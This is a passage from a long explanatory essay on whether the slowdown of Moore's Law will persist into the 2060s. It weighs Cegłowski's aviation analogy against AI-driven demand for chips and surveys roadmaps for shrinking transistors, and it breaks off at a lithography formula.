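# Will the End of Moore's Law Last into the 2060s? Long-Run Forecasts of Computing Hardware and the Internet

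## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on an economically made computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described the trend in 1965, and the industry kept it up for about half a century. Along with this growth, processors ran faster, used less energy per calculation and cost less for the work they did. Several of these trends have since slowed or stopped. People disagree about which ones, whether any will resume, and how different the computers and networks of the 2060s will be as a result.

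Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs a bookmarking site, gave one answer in *Web Design* (2014), a talk to designers published on his website, Idle Words. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would look "recognizably the same as the Internet today", but added, "Unless we screw it up." His main analogy was aviation, where airliners stopped getting faster once they were good enough.

The prediction combines the claim that exponential growth in hardware is over and won't come back with the claim that the internet will keep its present form. Either could be true without the other. Chips could stall while people build something quite different out of them, or chips could improve a thousandfold while the internet keeps its protocols, the agreed rules by which computers exchange data. Something like the second case had already happened by 2014, when the protocols were 40 years old by Cegłowski's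 own count and had survived four decades of exponential growth in hardware.

He was more careful about hardware than summaries of him tend to be. He granted that Moore's Law "still technically holds", but said that its "spirit", the popular expectation that computers always get faster, had broken. So it matters a good deal which trend has ended.

### Moore's two papers

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. In the kind that almost all present chips use, the voltage on a terminal called the gate controls whether current flows between two other terminals. A few transistors together make a logic gate, which computes one simple function. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. A processor consists of many logic gates connected together. A chip, or integrated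 circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries the transistors and the wiring between them. The standard technology, CMOS, pairs two types of transistor so that a logic gate uses almost no power except while its output is changing.

Moore (1965), then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, used a cost curve in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* to work out how many components to put on one chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so at first each one gets cheaper. But a bigger circuit is also more likely to contain a defect, and past some point the cost of defective chips outweighs the savings. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore estimated that this number was rising by "roughly a factor of two per year". He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component at a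 tenth of the 1965 cost, and 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he made this forecast by drawing a line through five points.

Moore's original definition includes price. He counted the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, rather than the most components anyone could fit on a chip.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, examined what had driven the trend. Component counts had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959, or sixteen annual doublings. Larger chips explained a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, for a combined factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. He saw no reason for chip area or line width to stop improving, but thought cleverness could contribute perhaps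 only another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

The two versions differ greatly over a decade. Doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024 in ten years, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. Cegłowski's wording, "every year or two", covers both, but only the slower version lasted. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years. That page doesn't mention cost, but Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's Law includes it, describing a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

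### Speed, energy and price

Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) point out in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* that Moore never said "computing performance doubles every 18 months", which is how many people know Moore's Law. Faster computers came from a separate regularity called Dennard scaling, in which smaller transistors use proportionally less power.

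Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, calculated what happens when engineers divide every length and voltage in a transistor by the same factor κ. The electric field inside stays the same, so the transistor behaves like a smaller version of the original but switches κ times faster. Each circuit uses κ² times less power and area, so the power per unit of area is unchanged. The group built transistors with κ = 5, thinning the insulating layer under the gate from 100 nanometres to 20, and measured voltages and currents about five times smaller, as predicted.

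The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) has the sum in one line:

Power density = (gates per unit area) × (capacitance per gate) × (clock rate) × (voltage)² = κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1

Capacitance is the charge needed to raise the voltage on a wire by a given amount, and the clock rate is the number of steps a processor takes per second. In practice κ was about 1.4 per generation, so each generation brought twice the transistors and a clock about 40% faster, without producing more heat.

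Koomey's law describes the growth of energy efficiency, measured in computing operations per joule (FLOP/J, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Koomey and colleagues divided the full-load speed of historical computers by the electricity they drew and found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. The series starts with ENIAC, which ran on vacuum tubes. Efficiency doubled even faster in the tube era, every 1.35 years, so the trend is older than the chip and can't be just a by-product of Moore's Law.

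Price-performance is the number of computing operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, and it is the figure that matters to most buyers. It can rise without smaller transistors, for instance if a chip's design suits its task better or if the manufacturer has already recovered the cost of the factory. If each new generation of chips costs too much to make, price-performance can stall even as transistors shrink. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025), the chip-industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson argues that the law has ended because the cost of a given area of silicon now rises faster than transistor density.

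### The clock-speed stall

Dennard scaling only works if the voltage falls each time transistors shrink. Dennard and colleagues had noticed in 1974 that how sharply a transistor turns off does not scale, so lowering the voltage at which it switches on lets more current leak through when it is supposed to be off. For decades, voltages were high enough that engineers could keep lowering them. According to a February 2026 post on the blog The Shape of Code, engineers then had difficulty getting below about 1 volt, and the insulating layer under the gate leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

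If the voltage stays fixed, the last factor in the formula above becomes 1 instead of 1/κ². Power density then rises by a factor of κ², so heat per unit of area doubles with every generation. If the clock rate stays fixed too, heat per unit of area still rises 1.4-fold per generation.

Designers had made matters worse by raising clock rates faster than the smaller transistors alone allowed. Air cooling can handle only about 130 watts per chip, according to the National Research Council, and Cegłowski described a 7 GHz Intel design (seven billion clock cycles a second) that gave off 150 watts. Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) says the practical ceiling has since been around 4 GHz, though chips can exceed it in bursts.

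The National Research Council found that single-processor performance, measured by clock rate, grew about 100-fold per decade before 2004, and forecast growth of about 2-fold per decade after that. Transistor counts kept growing at their earlier exponential rate. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares an Intel Pentium 4 from 2004 with a Core i7 from 2014. The newer chip's clock was only slightly faster and its rated power was lower (88 watts, down from 115), but it had about 1.4 billion transistors, up from 125 million.

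Much of the increase went into extra cores, which are separate processors on one chip that work in parallel. Extra cores help only if programmers can split a task between them, and they bring back the heat problem. *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025) notes that as core counts rise, the cores can't all run at full speed at once.

Energy efficiency kept improving, but more slowly. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey revisits his data and reports that peak efficiency doubled only every 2.6 years after 2000, so the gain per decade fell from roughly 83-fold to 14-fold. He dates the end of Dennard scaling to about 2000, while most others say 2004 to 2006. The exact year matters less than the fact that, on the same chips, clock speed stalled, efficiency gains slowed and transistor counts kept rising.

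### What a growth rate adds up to

A quantity that grows by a fraction r each year has multiplied by (1 + r)ᵗ after t years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

Doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

At 5% growth a year, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0488, or 14.2 years. At 40%, it is 0.693 / 0.336, or 2.1 years, which is close to Moore's 1975 rate. The table adds a middle case and projects all three to 2060.

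| Growth per year | Doubling time | After 10 years | From 2026 to 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.2 years | 1.6-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2-fold | about 490-fold |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 29-fold | about 93,000-fold |

If computing improves by 20% a year instead of 40%, it will be almost 500 times better in 2060 than it is now, but 190 times worse than it would have been at 40%. At 5% a year, it would take 34 years to improve as much as it would in five years at 40%.

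### Slowing, stopping and staying stopped

A slowdown means that growth continues at a lower rate, while a plateau means that it stops or becomes too slow to matter over decades. Moore's 1975 revision and the change in energy efficiency after 2000 were both slowdowns. Clock speed is the clearest example of a plateau; Constantin describes it in *The Transistor Cliff* as flat since 2004.

Declarations that Moore's Law is dead tend to blur the difference between a slowdown and a plateau. Digital Trends' *The death of Moore's Law is finally starting to stink* collects several, including one from the MIT professor Charles Leiserson in 2016 and one from Nvidia's chief executive in 2022, which Intel's chief executive contradicted within days. The computer scientist John Hennessy, in slides for a 2026 talk at Stanford, shows the time between chip generations getting longer and calls this a "slowdown",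 which seems right for that evidence. The hardware half of Cegłowski's prediction requires a plateau, so growth of 20% a year would prove it wrong, even though that would be a severe slowdown by historical standards.

Measurements can settle whether the trend has ended, but not whether it will stay ended. That depends on every technology that anyone tries in the next few decades, and data on past chips can't rule out that one of them will restart the trend. Engineers have got past a heat problem before. In the early 1980s, chips built with older transistor types were running too hot, and the National Research Council credits the move to CMOS with cutting the energy per operation by more than a factor of ten. The earlier replacement of vacuum tubes by transistors brought an even larger gain. Koomey and colleagues found a gap of about a hundredfold between the most and least efficient computers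 of around 1960, when both technologies were on the market.

Clock speed is the best evidence on the other side. It stalled about twenty years ago, and nobody has got it rising again, though anyone who did could have made a fortune.

The forecast for the 2060s depends on which of these trends is meant. If only clock speed stays flat, programs that can't be split into parallel parts stay slow, but most other computing improves. If energy efficiency stalls, phones are affected first, because they have to run on a few watts to stay cool enough to hold. Further growth then has to happen in data centres and use more electricity. If price-performance keeps rising, ordinary devices keep changing even if transistors stay at their present size.

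Transistor counts alone are a poor guide over forty years. Doubling every two years from the 2021 average would put about 61 quadrillion transistors on a chip in 2061, a millionfold increase. If the cost per transistor stayed the same, the chip would also cost a million times as much, and nobody would buy it. Transistor counts can grow faster than the cost per transistor falls for some years, but they can't keep doing so for four decades.

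## The argument that computing will level off as aviation did

Cegłowski's forecast leans on a long comparison with aircraft. His talk on Idle Words is full of jokes and stories, and he never set the argument out step by step, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Each further gain in performance costs more and yields less.
2. Faster machines have side effects that people dislike.
3. Existing machines are good enough, so few buyers will pay for faster ones.
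4. A trend that stalls for these reasons stays stalled.
5. So computing settles into a mature form, and the internet settles with it.

He stated the first three as the reasons airliners stopped getting faster, and said the same was now happening to computers. He left the fourth unstated, but without it his argument would only describe computing in 2014 and couldn't forecast 2060.

### How airliners stopped getting faster

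Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine a Boeing engineer in 1965 guessing what air travel would look like in 2014. The engineer would have seen airliners get about six times faster since he was a boy.

| Airliner | Entered service | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Junkers G 24 | 1925 | 170 km/h |
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 333 km/h |
| Boeing Stratocruiser | 1949 | 480 km/h |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | nearly 1,000 km/h |
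| Boeing 747 | 1970 | about 900 km/h |
| Concorde | 1976 (retired 2003) | about 2,180 km/h |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | about 900 km/h |

The speeds are Cegłowski's, apart from those of the 747 and Concorde. Between the G 24 and the 707, speed doubled about every 13 years, and Boeing was already designing a faster airliner, the 2707, to carry passengers at about 2,900 km/h, almost three times the speed of sound. Boeing's top engineers worked on the 2707, while a less favoured team worked on the 747, which airlines were expected to switch to freight once the 2707 arrived. Congress cut off the 2707's funding in 1971, and Boeing kept building 747s until 2022.

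Faster flight was physically possible. The SR-71, an American spy plane that flew at three times the speed of sound, was in service for decades, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years. But drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so going faster takes a lot more fuel. Concorde burned roughly as much fuel as a 747 to cross the Atlantic, with about a quarter as many people on board. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service.

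This history weakens the hope that a new technology will again keep chips improving. Jets kept aviation improving when they replaced propellers, but nothing came after them that airlines wanted to buy in quantity.

However, airliner speed doubled only about two and a half times before it stopped rising, while transistor counts doubled nearly 25 times between 1971 and 2021. It isn't clear whether this longer run makes a plateau in computing more or less likely. A trend that has overcome so many obstacles may overcome more, or it may have used up most of the room for improvement.

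### Costs and side effects

The premise about rising costs holds up well for chips. Cegłowski pointed out that Intel had to build a new factory and production line every two years, and the cost of research and factories has kept climbing since. But rising costs stop progress only if income doesn't keep up. Supersonic airliners never earned enough to pay for their successors, whereas chip revenue is growing quickly. The market research firm Gartner (2026) expects it to reach $1.6 trillion worldwide in 2026, up 92% in a year. Over half of that is from memory, which has become much more expensive, so revenue is growing faster than the number of chips people are getting. Still, the industry can afford a great deal of research as long as buyers keep paying, so the cost premise depends heavily on the one about demand.

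Side effects seriously hindered supersonic flight. The US Air Force flew supersonic planes over Oklahoma City for six months to test whether the noise bothered people, and found that it did. Exhaust from the planes also harmed the ozone layer. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, which ruled out many potential routes for supersonic airliners.

It's hard to find an equivalent in computing to the sonic booms that the United States banned as a nuisance. No government has banned fast processors on those grounds, and the heat they give off is mostly their owners' problem. Cegłowski instead pointed to the social costs of putting everything online, such as the loss of privacy. Those costs are real, but they come from what companies do with people's data, and slower processors wouldn't prevent much of that.

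AI has since had a side effect that he didn't anticipate. Data centres have bought so much memory that its price more than doubled in twelve months, according to a Gartner forecast from October, reported in *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027* (Gibson, 2026). Phones and PCs need memory too. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the drop to memory costs, and IDC, another market research firm, expects no recovery before 2028. It also expects the average phone to cost 16.5% more in 2027, at $682, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). So people who are content with an ordinary phone are paying more for it because other people want more computing.

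### Whether existing machines are good enough

Cegłowski's best argument was about demand. Very few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six, he said, and few now needed faster devices. People were moving from desktops to laptops and then to phones, each with a weaker processor than the last, and nobody minded. They wanted a better screen, a longer-lasting battery and, above all, a better internet connection.

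He took this too far when he said that Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor but wouldn't, just as Boeing could make an airliner that flew at three times the speed of sound. Hobbyists who cool their chips with liquid helium have only just got past 9 GHz. Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat, much more than because of a lack of interested buyers. This matters for the forecast because new demand can revive something that people stopped paying for, but it can't remove a physical limit.

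On consumer devices, the spending figures support him. Gartner (2015) put worldwide spending on devices, such as phones and PCs, at $693 billion in 2014, and Gibson reports that its forecast for 2026 is $847 billion. That is a rise of 22% in twelve years. US consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same period, so spending on devices has fallen in real terms. The comparison is rough, because exchange rates moved and Gartner may have redrawn its categories. The recent collapse in phone sales is weaker evidence for him than it looks, because phones became more expensive, manufacturers cut supply, and people put off buying many things they want when the price jumps. It still gives him some support, since a buyer who can wait two years for a new phone presumably has one that works.

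Spending on data-centre systems, by contrast, rises sixfold in the same two forecasts, from $142 billion in 2014 to $879 billion in 2026. About half of the increase comes in 2026, since Gartner (2026) gives $506 billion for 2025. Data-centre spending has overtaken spending on devices, and Gartner expects it to reach $1.37 trillion in 2027. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports an estimate by the analysts TrendForce that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion on capital investments in 2026, up 106%. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon account for $720 billion to $740 billion by their own forecasts, as totalled in EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026).

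Some of that money goes on buildings and overpriced memory, so it helps to count the computing power itself. The research group Epoch AI measures it in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, by dividing each chip's theoretical number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The estimates are rough, and most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, but the growth is far too large for that to matter much. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew about sixfold, and Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown that are not statistically significant.

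Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that by January 2026, chip companies had sold the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to another 2 million. The largest known AI data center holds the equivalent of about 1.5 million. As one example of how quickly demand appeared, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the AI company Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

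Cegłowski missed this because he expected little from AI. He told the designers that anyone doing serious work in the field would say that progress was "slow and linear". His example of the state of the art was a simulation of a nematode worm with 302 neurons, which could wiggle. By Epoch AI's count, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI also combines many tests of AI ability into one index. On that index, the best models gained 14 points a year after September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer, came out. Models without that ability had gained 6 points a year. The recent gains are linear, so Cegłowski may have been technically right on that point, though equal steps on such an index needn't be equal steps in usefulness. But progress has not been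 slow. In August 2026, a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

The claim that few people will pay for more computing is false as a general statement, because "good enough" always means good enough for some task. Computing gained a new task that can use almost any amount of hardware, while aviation never gained one that required large numbers of people to arrive three hours sooner.

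A defender of Cegłowski could reply that governments paid for the SR-71 too, and it did nothing for airline passengers. On this view, AI companies are like the military buyers of aircraft, a few rich customers with unusual needs. This is partly right, since the average person's laptop hasn't changed much. But the SR-71 was a sideline of the aircraft industry, whereas data centres now spend more on equipment than everyone in the world spends on devices. Ordinary people also use AI. Their phones are good enough to send the requests, but the machines that process them still fall far short of what is needed.

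A better defence is that the boom consists largely of buying more chips, as airlines after 1970 bought more planes of the same speed. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. If total computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, higher spending must account for the remaining factor of about 1.7. Spending can't grow that fast for long. If data-centre spending kept growing at the 55.5% that Gartner forecasts for 2027, it would exceed the present output of the world economy by 2038. Demand for AI has given the chip industry time and money, but by the 2060s any further growth will have to come mainly from better hardware.

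### Whether stalled trends stay stalled

Supersonic passenger flight is the best evidence for the premise that stalls last. Congress stopped the 2707 more than fifty years ago, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. The American company Boom Supersonic has made the most advanced attempt to revive such flights, and its small test aircraft broke the sound barrier in January 2025. That June, President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land. But Boom has yet to fly its full-size airliner, which is designed to fly at 1.7 times the speed of sound, slower than Concorde. In December 2025 the company announced that it would also sell a version of its engine to generate electricity for AI data centres, partly to pay for the plane.

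Cegłowski's second example, spaceflight, has held up less well. He complained in 2014 that the United States could no longer launch astronauts into orbit and had to ask the Russians, which was true because NASA had retired the Space Shuttle in 2011. But a week after his talk on 9 September, NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to build new crew capsules. SpaceX flew its first two astronauts to the space station in May 2020. Boeing's capsule didn't carry anyone until June 2024, and it returned without its crew because NASA didn't trust its thrusters.

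Launch costs changed more than crewed flight did. The NASA engineer Harry Jones calculated in 2018 that putting a kilogram into low orbit had cost about $18,500 on average from 1970 to 2000, with no clear trend. The Shuttle cost around $54,500 per kilogram. The price on SpaceX's Falcon 9 was about $2,720, a seventh of the old average, although the cheaper Russian rockets had already been well below that average. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and flew a used one in March 2017. It launched six Falcon rockets in 2014 and 134 in 2024.

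This trend had stalled for about thirty years, then resumed without any new physics. The Falcon 9 burns kerosene and liquid oxygen, as rockets did in the 1950s. SpaceX made the rocket cheaper to build and began reusing its most expensive part. It also became its own largest customer by launching thousands of satellites for its internet service.

Launch prices then took a step down, but so far they have not begun a new exponential decline. SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 launch for $62 million in 2018 and for about $70 million in 2024, which is only slightly less after inflation. The company's own costs have probably fallen further than its prices. Much of what the engineer of 1965 expected still hasn't happened. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, and there are no bases there or on Mars.

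A stall can last half a century or end within a few years, and you can't tell which from its age. It helps to ask what is holding the trend back. Drag and noise limit supersonic airliners, and money can't do much about either. Launch costs were high largely because of a wasteful practice that someone could stop. Clock speed looks more like the supersonic case, since more demand for computing doesn't stop transistors from leaking current. But there may be plenty of waste elsewhere in computing, and AI companies now have a strong reason to look for it.

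### Cheaper flights at the same speed

Speed is also only one measure of an airliner. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found in 2020 that new jets burned 41% less fuel per passenger-kilometre in 2019 than in 1970. Lemire (2015), in *We need to go beyond the web*, says that the real cost of flying had halved over a few decades, even though fuel and taxes had gone up. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and more than 4 billion a year by the late 2010s, according to the World Bank.

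A Boeing engineer from 1965 would recognise a 787 at once, but might find it harder to believe that ordinary families fly abroad for a weekend. If computing followed the same path, the machines of 2060 would look familiar and run at familiar speeds, but they would be cheap enough to be used in far more places and for far more purposes. Cegłowski more or less hoped for this, as he wanted the industry to focus on making devices cheaper, more efficient and available to everyone. This outcome would fit his claim that the internet will look the same, but "recognizably the same" can then include a very large change in how people live.

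After their speed gains ended, both airliners and computers kept improving in other ways, but computers improved much faster. A 41% cut in airliners' fuel use over 49 years is an improvement of about 1% a year, and halving fares over about 35 years works out at about 2% a year. If the energy efficiency of computing improved by only 1% a year from now on, it would be about 1.4 times better in 2060, which is a plateau by any reasonable standard. In Koomey's data, even the slower gains in computers' peak energy efficiency after 2000 come to about 30% a year, a pace no aircraft maker has ever managed. Computing might yet slow to aviation's rate, but it hadn't by 2014 and still hasn't.

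### Lemire's reply

Daniel Lemire, a computer scientist in Montreal, replied to Cegłowski on his own blog in July 2015 and accepted most of the hardware argument. He did much of his serious work on a 2.2 GHz laptop, although he could easily have bought a faster one, and his website ran on an old AMD processor. He thought that for most people speed had become a nice extra, in computers as in planes.

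His reason for not wanting a faster plane applies to computers too. His flight to Europe took seven hours, but he also spent half an hour getting to the airport and an hour and a half waiting there. A plane twice as fast would cut the nine-hour trip to five and a half hours, and each further doubling would save less. A faster processor likewise shortens only the time spent waiting for the processor. If a web page is slow because of the network, a new chip hardly helps.

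Lemire disagreed with the conclusion that the web of 2015 would be good enough in 30 years, because it did nothing to solve some urgent problems. Schools still taught much as they had in the 1920s. By 2060 a quarter or more of the population in many countries would be over 65, and these people would need health monitoring, help with failing memories and ways to keep working. Software was the cheapest way to provide these things, and it could do so on existing hardware. "We are not even within a factor of ten of what is possible," he wrote.

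This objection disputes the conclusion, not the premises about hardware. Even if chips never improved again, people could keep finding new uses for them, so computing wouldn't have to level off. The objection is weak as a forecast because needing something doesn't make it happen. By Lemire's own account, schools had long needed better technology without getting it. He also suggested that Cegłowski was conservative because his bookmarking business depended on conservative customers, which may be true but doesn't affect whether the prediction is right.

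Only some of Lemire's post has held up. He thought PCs wouldn't be around for much longer, but people still buy them. He also expected the next big change to come from better software on the hardware people already had. Around 2000, he recalled, people had dreamed of software agents that would look things up and find clients for them on the web, but they got Twitter and Uber instead. Such agents now exist, but they needed millions of new chips to run on. Epoch AI's *AI chips* tracks the world's capacity to run them, which grew 4.6-fold in a year.

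## How fast transistors are still shrinking, and the roadmap to 2038

For most of the chip industry's history, better hardware meant smaller transistors. They are still shrinking, though far more slowly than before 2020, and the industry has a fairly detailed plan for shrinking them until 2038.

### Transistors per chip and transistors per area

The newest data on transistor counts come from a database that MIT released in November 2026. Koomey (2026), in *MIT processor database just released*, says he and a colleague started it about five years earlier with money from a client at Sony PlayStation who wanted to show his engineers recent trends in computing. It covers CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, and GPUs, the highly parallel processors used for much of the computation in AI. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, plots the CPUs of 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles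 every two years. He concludes that Moore's Law is "definitely slowing" but doesn't estimate by how much.

An automated analysis of a different list found no clear slowdown. The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026) uses Wikipedia's table of processors and gives a doubling time of 2.12 years for 1970 to 2026. The estimate since 2009 is 2.44 years, but with a margin of error from 1.96 to 3.24, so the difference could be chance. This is weak evidence against Koomey, because a noisy sample can easily hide a real slowdown. The list also became less consistent over time, since the early entries are almost all single chips and the later ones include packages of several chips sold as one processor. Apple's M1 Ultra, for example, has 114 billion transistors because it joins two chips of 57 billion each.

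Joining chips raises the count without making any transistor smaller. Transistor density, the number of transistors or standard logic cells that fit in a given area, is a better measure of shrinking. From the early 1970s to 2020, the density of the leading chips doubled about every 2.5 years. Apple's M1 laptop processor came out in late 2020. Five years later, the densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than the M1, while the old trend would have made them four times as dense. At that rate, density takes more than eleven years to double. The M1 was somewhat ahead of the trend and the next generation of chips was about to go on sale, but that can't explain most of the gap.

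### Why memory shrinks less than logic

A processor keeps the data it needs soonest in SRAM, a fast memory on the same chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips for Apple, Nvidia and others, used the same size of SRAM cell in its N5 node, the process behind Apple's M1, and in N3E, which followed in 2024. (A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. The numbers in the names look like nanometres but no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip.) TSMC's next node, N2, went into production at the end of 2025 and stores about 38 megabits per square millimetre, according to 3D InCites' *3D integration themes become a reality at IEDM 2024* (2025). That is a gain of just under 20% in about five years.

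SRAM is hard to shrink because the strengths of the six transistors in each cell have to be in the right proportion, or reading the cell can flip its bit. Four of the transistors form two inverters, which are logic gates that turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse. Each inverter's output feeds the other, so the pair stays in whichever state it was last in. The other two transistors connect the pair to the wires for reading and writing. Smaller transistors differ more from one another by chance, and in a chip with hundreds of millions of cells, even very rare mismatches will turn up somewhere.

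Designers had also used up most of the ways to shrink SRAM before they did so for logic. In the transistors of the 2010s, current ran through upright fins of silicon. A transistor in a logic cell usually had several fins, so designers could shrink the cell by removing some. The densest SRAM cells already had one fin per transistor and couldn't be shrunk this way. According to SemiWiki, logic now packs its transistors about as tightly as SRAM does, and analog and input/output circuits, like SRAM, are shrinking more slowly than logic.

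DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, has a different problem. It stores each bit as charge on a capacitor, a pair of surfaces with an insulator between them. The charge has to be large enough to detect at the far end of a long wire, and the amount a capacitor can hold depends on the area of its surfaces, so engineers have to make capacitors taller as they make them narrower. The capacitors are now thin columns, on their way to being about 100 times as tall as they are wide. DRAM improved exponentially until around 2010, but since then its density has only roughly doubled per decade.

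Memory makers hope to get around this by building DRAM cells in layers, as they already do with flash storage. The Belgian research centre imec has a related plan for AI chips, in which processor and memory sit on an interposer, a piece of silicon that connects them. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) reports that imec wants to put memory into the interposer itself, with memory density rising from 40 megabits per square millimetre now to 300 around 2041. This would help a lot if it works, because AI processors often sit idle until data arrives.

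### Nanosheets and power from below

Until the 2010s, the channel, the part of a transistor that carries current, was flat, and the gate lay on top. As engineers shortened the channel, the gate lost control of the current farthest from it, and more leaked through. Making the channel a raised fin reduced the leakage because the gate could cover three sides of it. With N2, TSMC has moved to nanosheets, which are thin, stacked horizontal sheets of silicon with the gate all the way around each. Designers can make the sheets wider to carry more current or narrower to save power.

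Nanosheets leak less current, but they don't let engineers put gates much closer together. The distance from one gate to the next, called the gate pitch, has to leave room for the gate, some insulation and a metal contact. 3D InCites reports that at a conference in December 2024, Victor Moroz of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, said channels were close to the limit of how far they can shrink. At the same conference, Intel showed a gate only 6 nanometres long, which might allow a little more shrinking. Most of the remaining improvement comes from arranging the parts of a chip differently.

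One such change is backside power delivery. Normally the wiring for both signals and power is above the transistors. In an advanced chip, the current may pass through 15 or more layers of metal to reach the transistors, losing energy on the way. The power lines also take up space that signal wires could use. With backside power, the manufacturer grinds the silicon very thin and brings the current in from underneath.

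TSMC's first node of this kind, A16, packs 7% to 10% more onto a chip than the comparable version of N2 and uses 15% to 20% less power at the same speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). These gains are useful, but a chipmaker can move the power lines to the back of the chip only once. After that, imec expects manufacturers to start moving some of the signal wires there too.

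### Stacked transistors

The two types of transistor in CMOS, n-type and p-type, currently sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks one on top of the other, so a logic cell needs less area. Intel's experiments suggest that stacking them can shrink logic circuits by 30% to 50%.

Engineers can make a CFET in two ways. In the monolithic method, they carve both transistors out of one tall stack of layers in a single run of steps. In the sequential method, they make the top and bottom transistors separately. This simplifies each step, but they have to flip the wafer twice, which distorts it slightly and makes the connections hard to line up. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* therefore favours the monolithic method as the faster route to production.

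imec also reports that a new way of connecting the bottom transistors from below raised the share of them that worked from 45% to 85%, and let them carry five times as much current. That is good progress for a laboratory. A processor has tens of billions of transistors, though, and it would be useless if even a tiny fraction of the present 15% failed. TechInsights' *IBM's NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET* traces the idea to the French institute CEA-Leti around 2006, so engineers have been working on CFETs for twenty years without getting one into a product.

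IBM gave up on CFETs in early 2024 in favour of its own design, the nanostack, which it unveiled in June 2026. IBM's engineers bond two wafers with a very thin insulating layer between them and set the upper transistors slightly to the side of the lower ones. They can also use a different channel material in each layer of transistors. IBM (2026) reports nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, about twice the density of IBM's 2021 prototype, and a 40% scaling gain for SRAM.

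Doubling in five years is well below Moore's rate but faster than anything TSMC has announced. However, IBM is comparing one prototype with another, and the working circuit it describes is an inverter, the simplest logic gate. The gains of 50% in performance or 70% in energy efficiency are projections. IBM thinks production could begin in as little as five years. For comparison, IBM showed its last prototype in 2021, TSMC started making N2 chips more than four years later, and IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* forecasts wide adoption of such chips closer to the end of the decade.

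### What TSMC will sell by 2029

TSMC's plans are a better guide to the next few years, because the company would let down its customers if it missed them. Its A14 node, due in 2028, will fit 23% more logic into the same area than N2. A13, due in 2029, shrinks everything on A14 by about 3% in each direction, which adds another 6%. Together, the two nodes raise density by 30% in four years, and at that pace it would take about ten years to double.

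TSMC also gives a figure for a whole chip, which it assumes to be 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog. On that measure, A14 is 20% denser than N2. For both figures to be right, the memory and analog parts together must become roughly 17% denser. This estimate is loose because TSMC rounds its figures, but it suggests that SRAM has started to shrink again, though slowly.

None of these nodes uses the newest printing machines. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and the smallest feature they can print follows a simple rule:

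Smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

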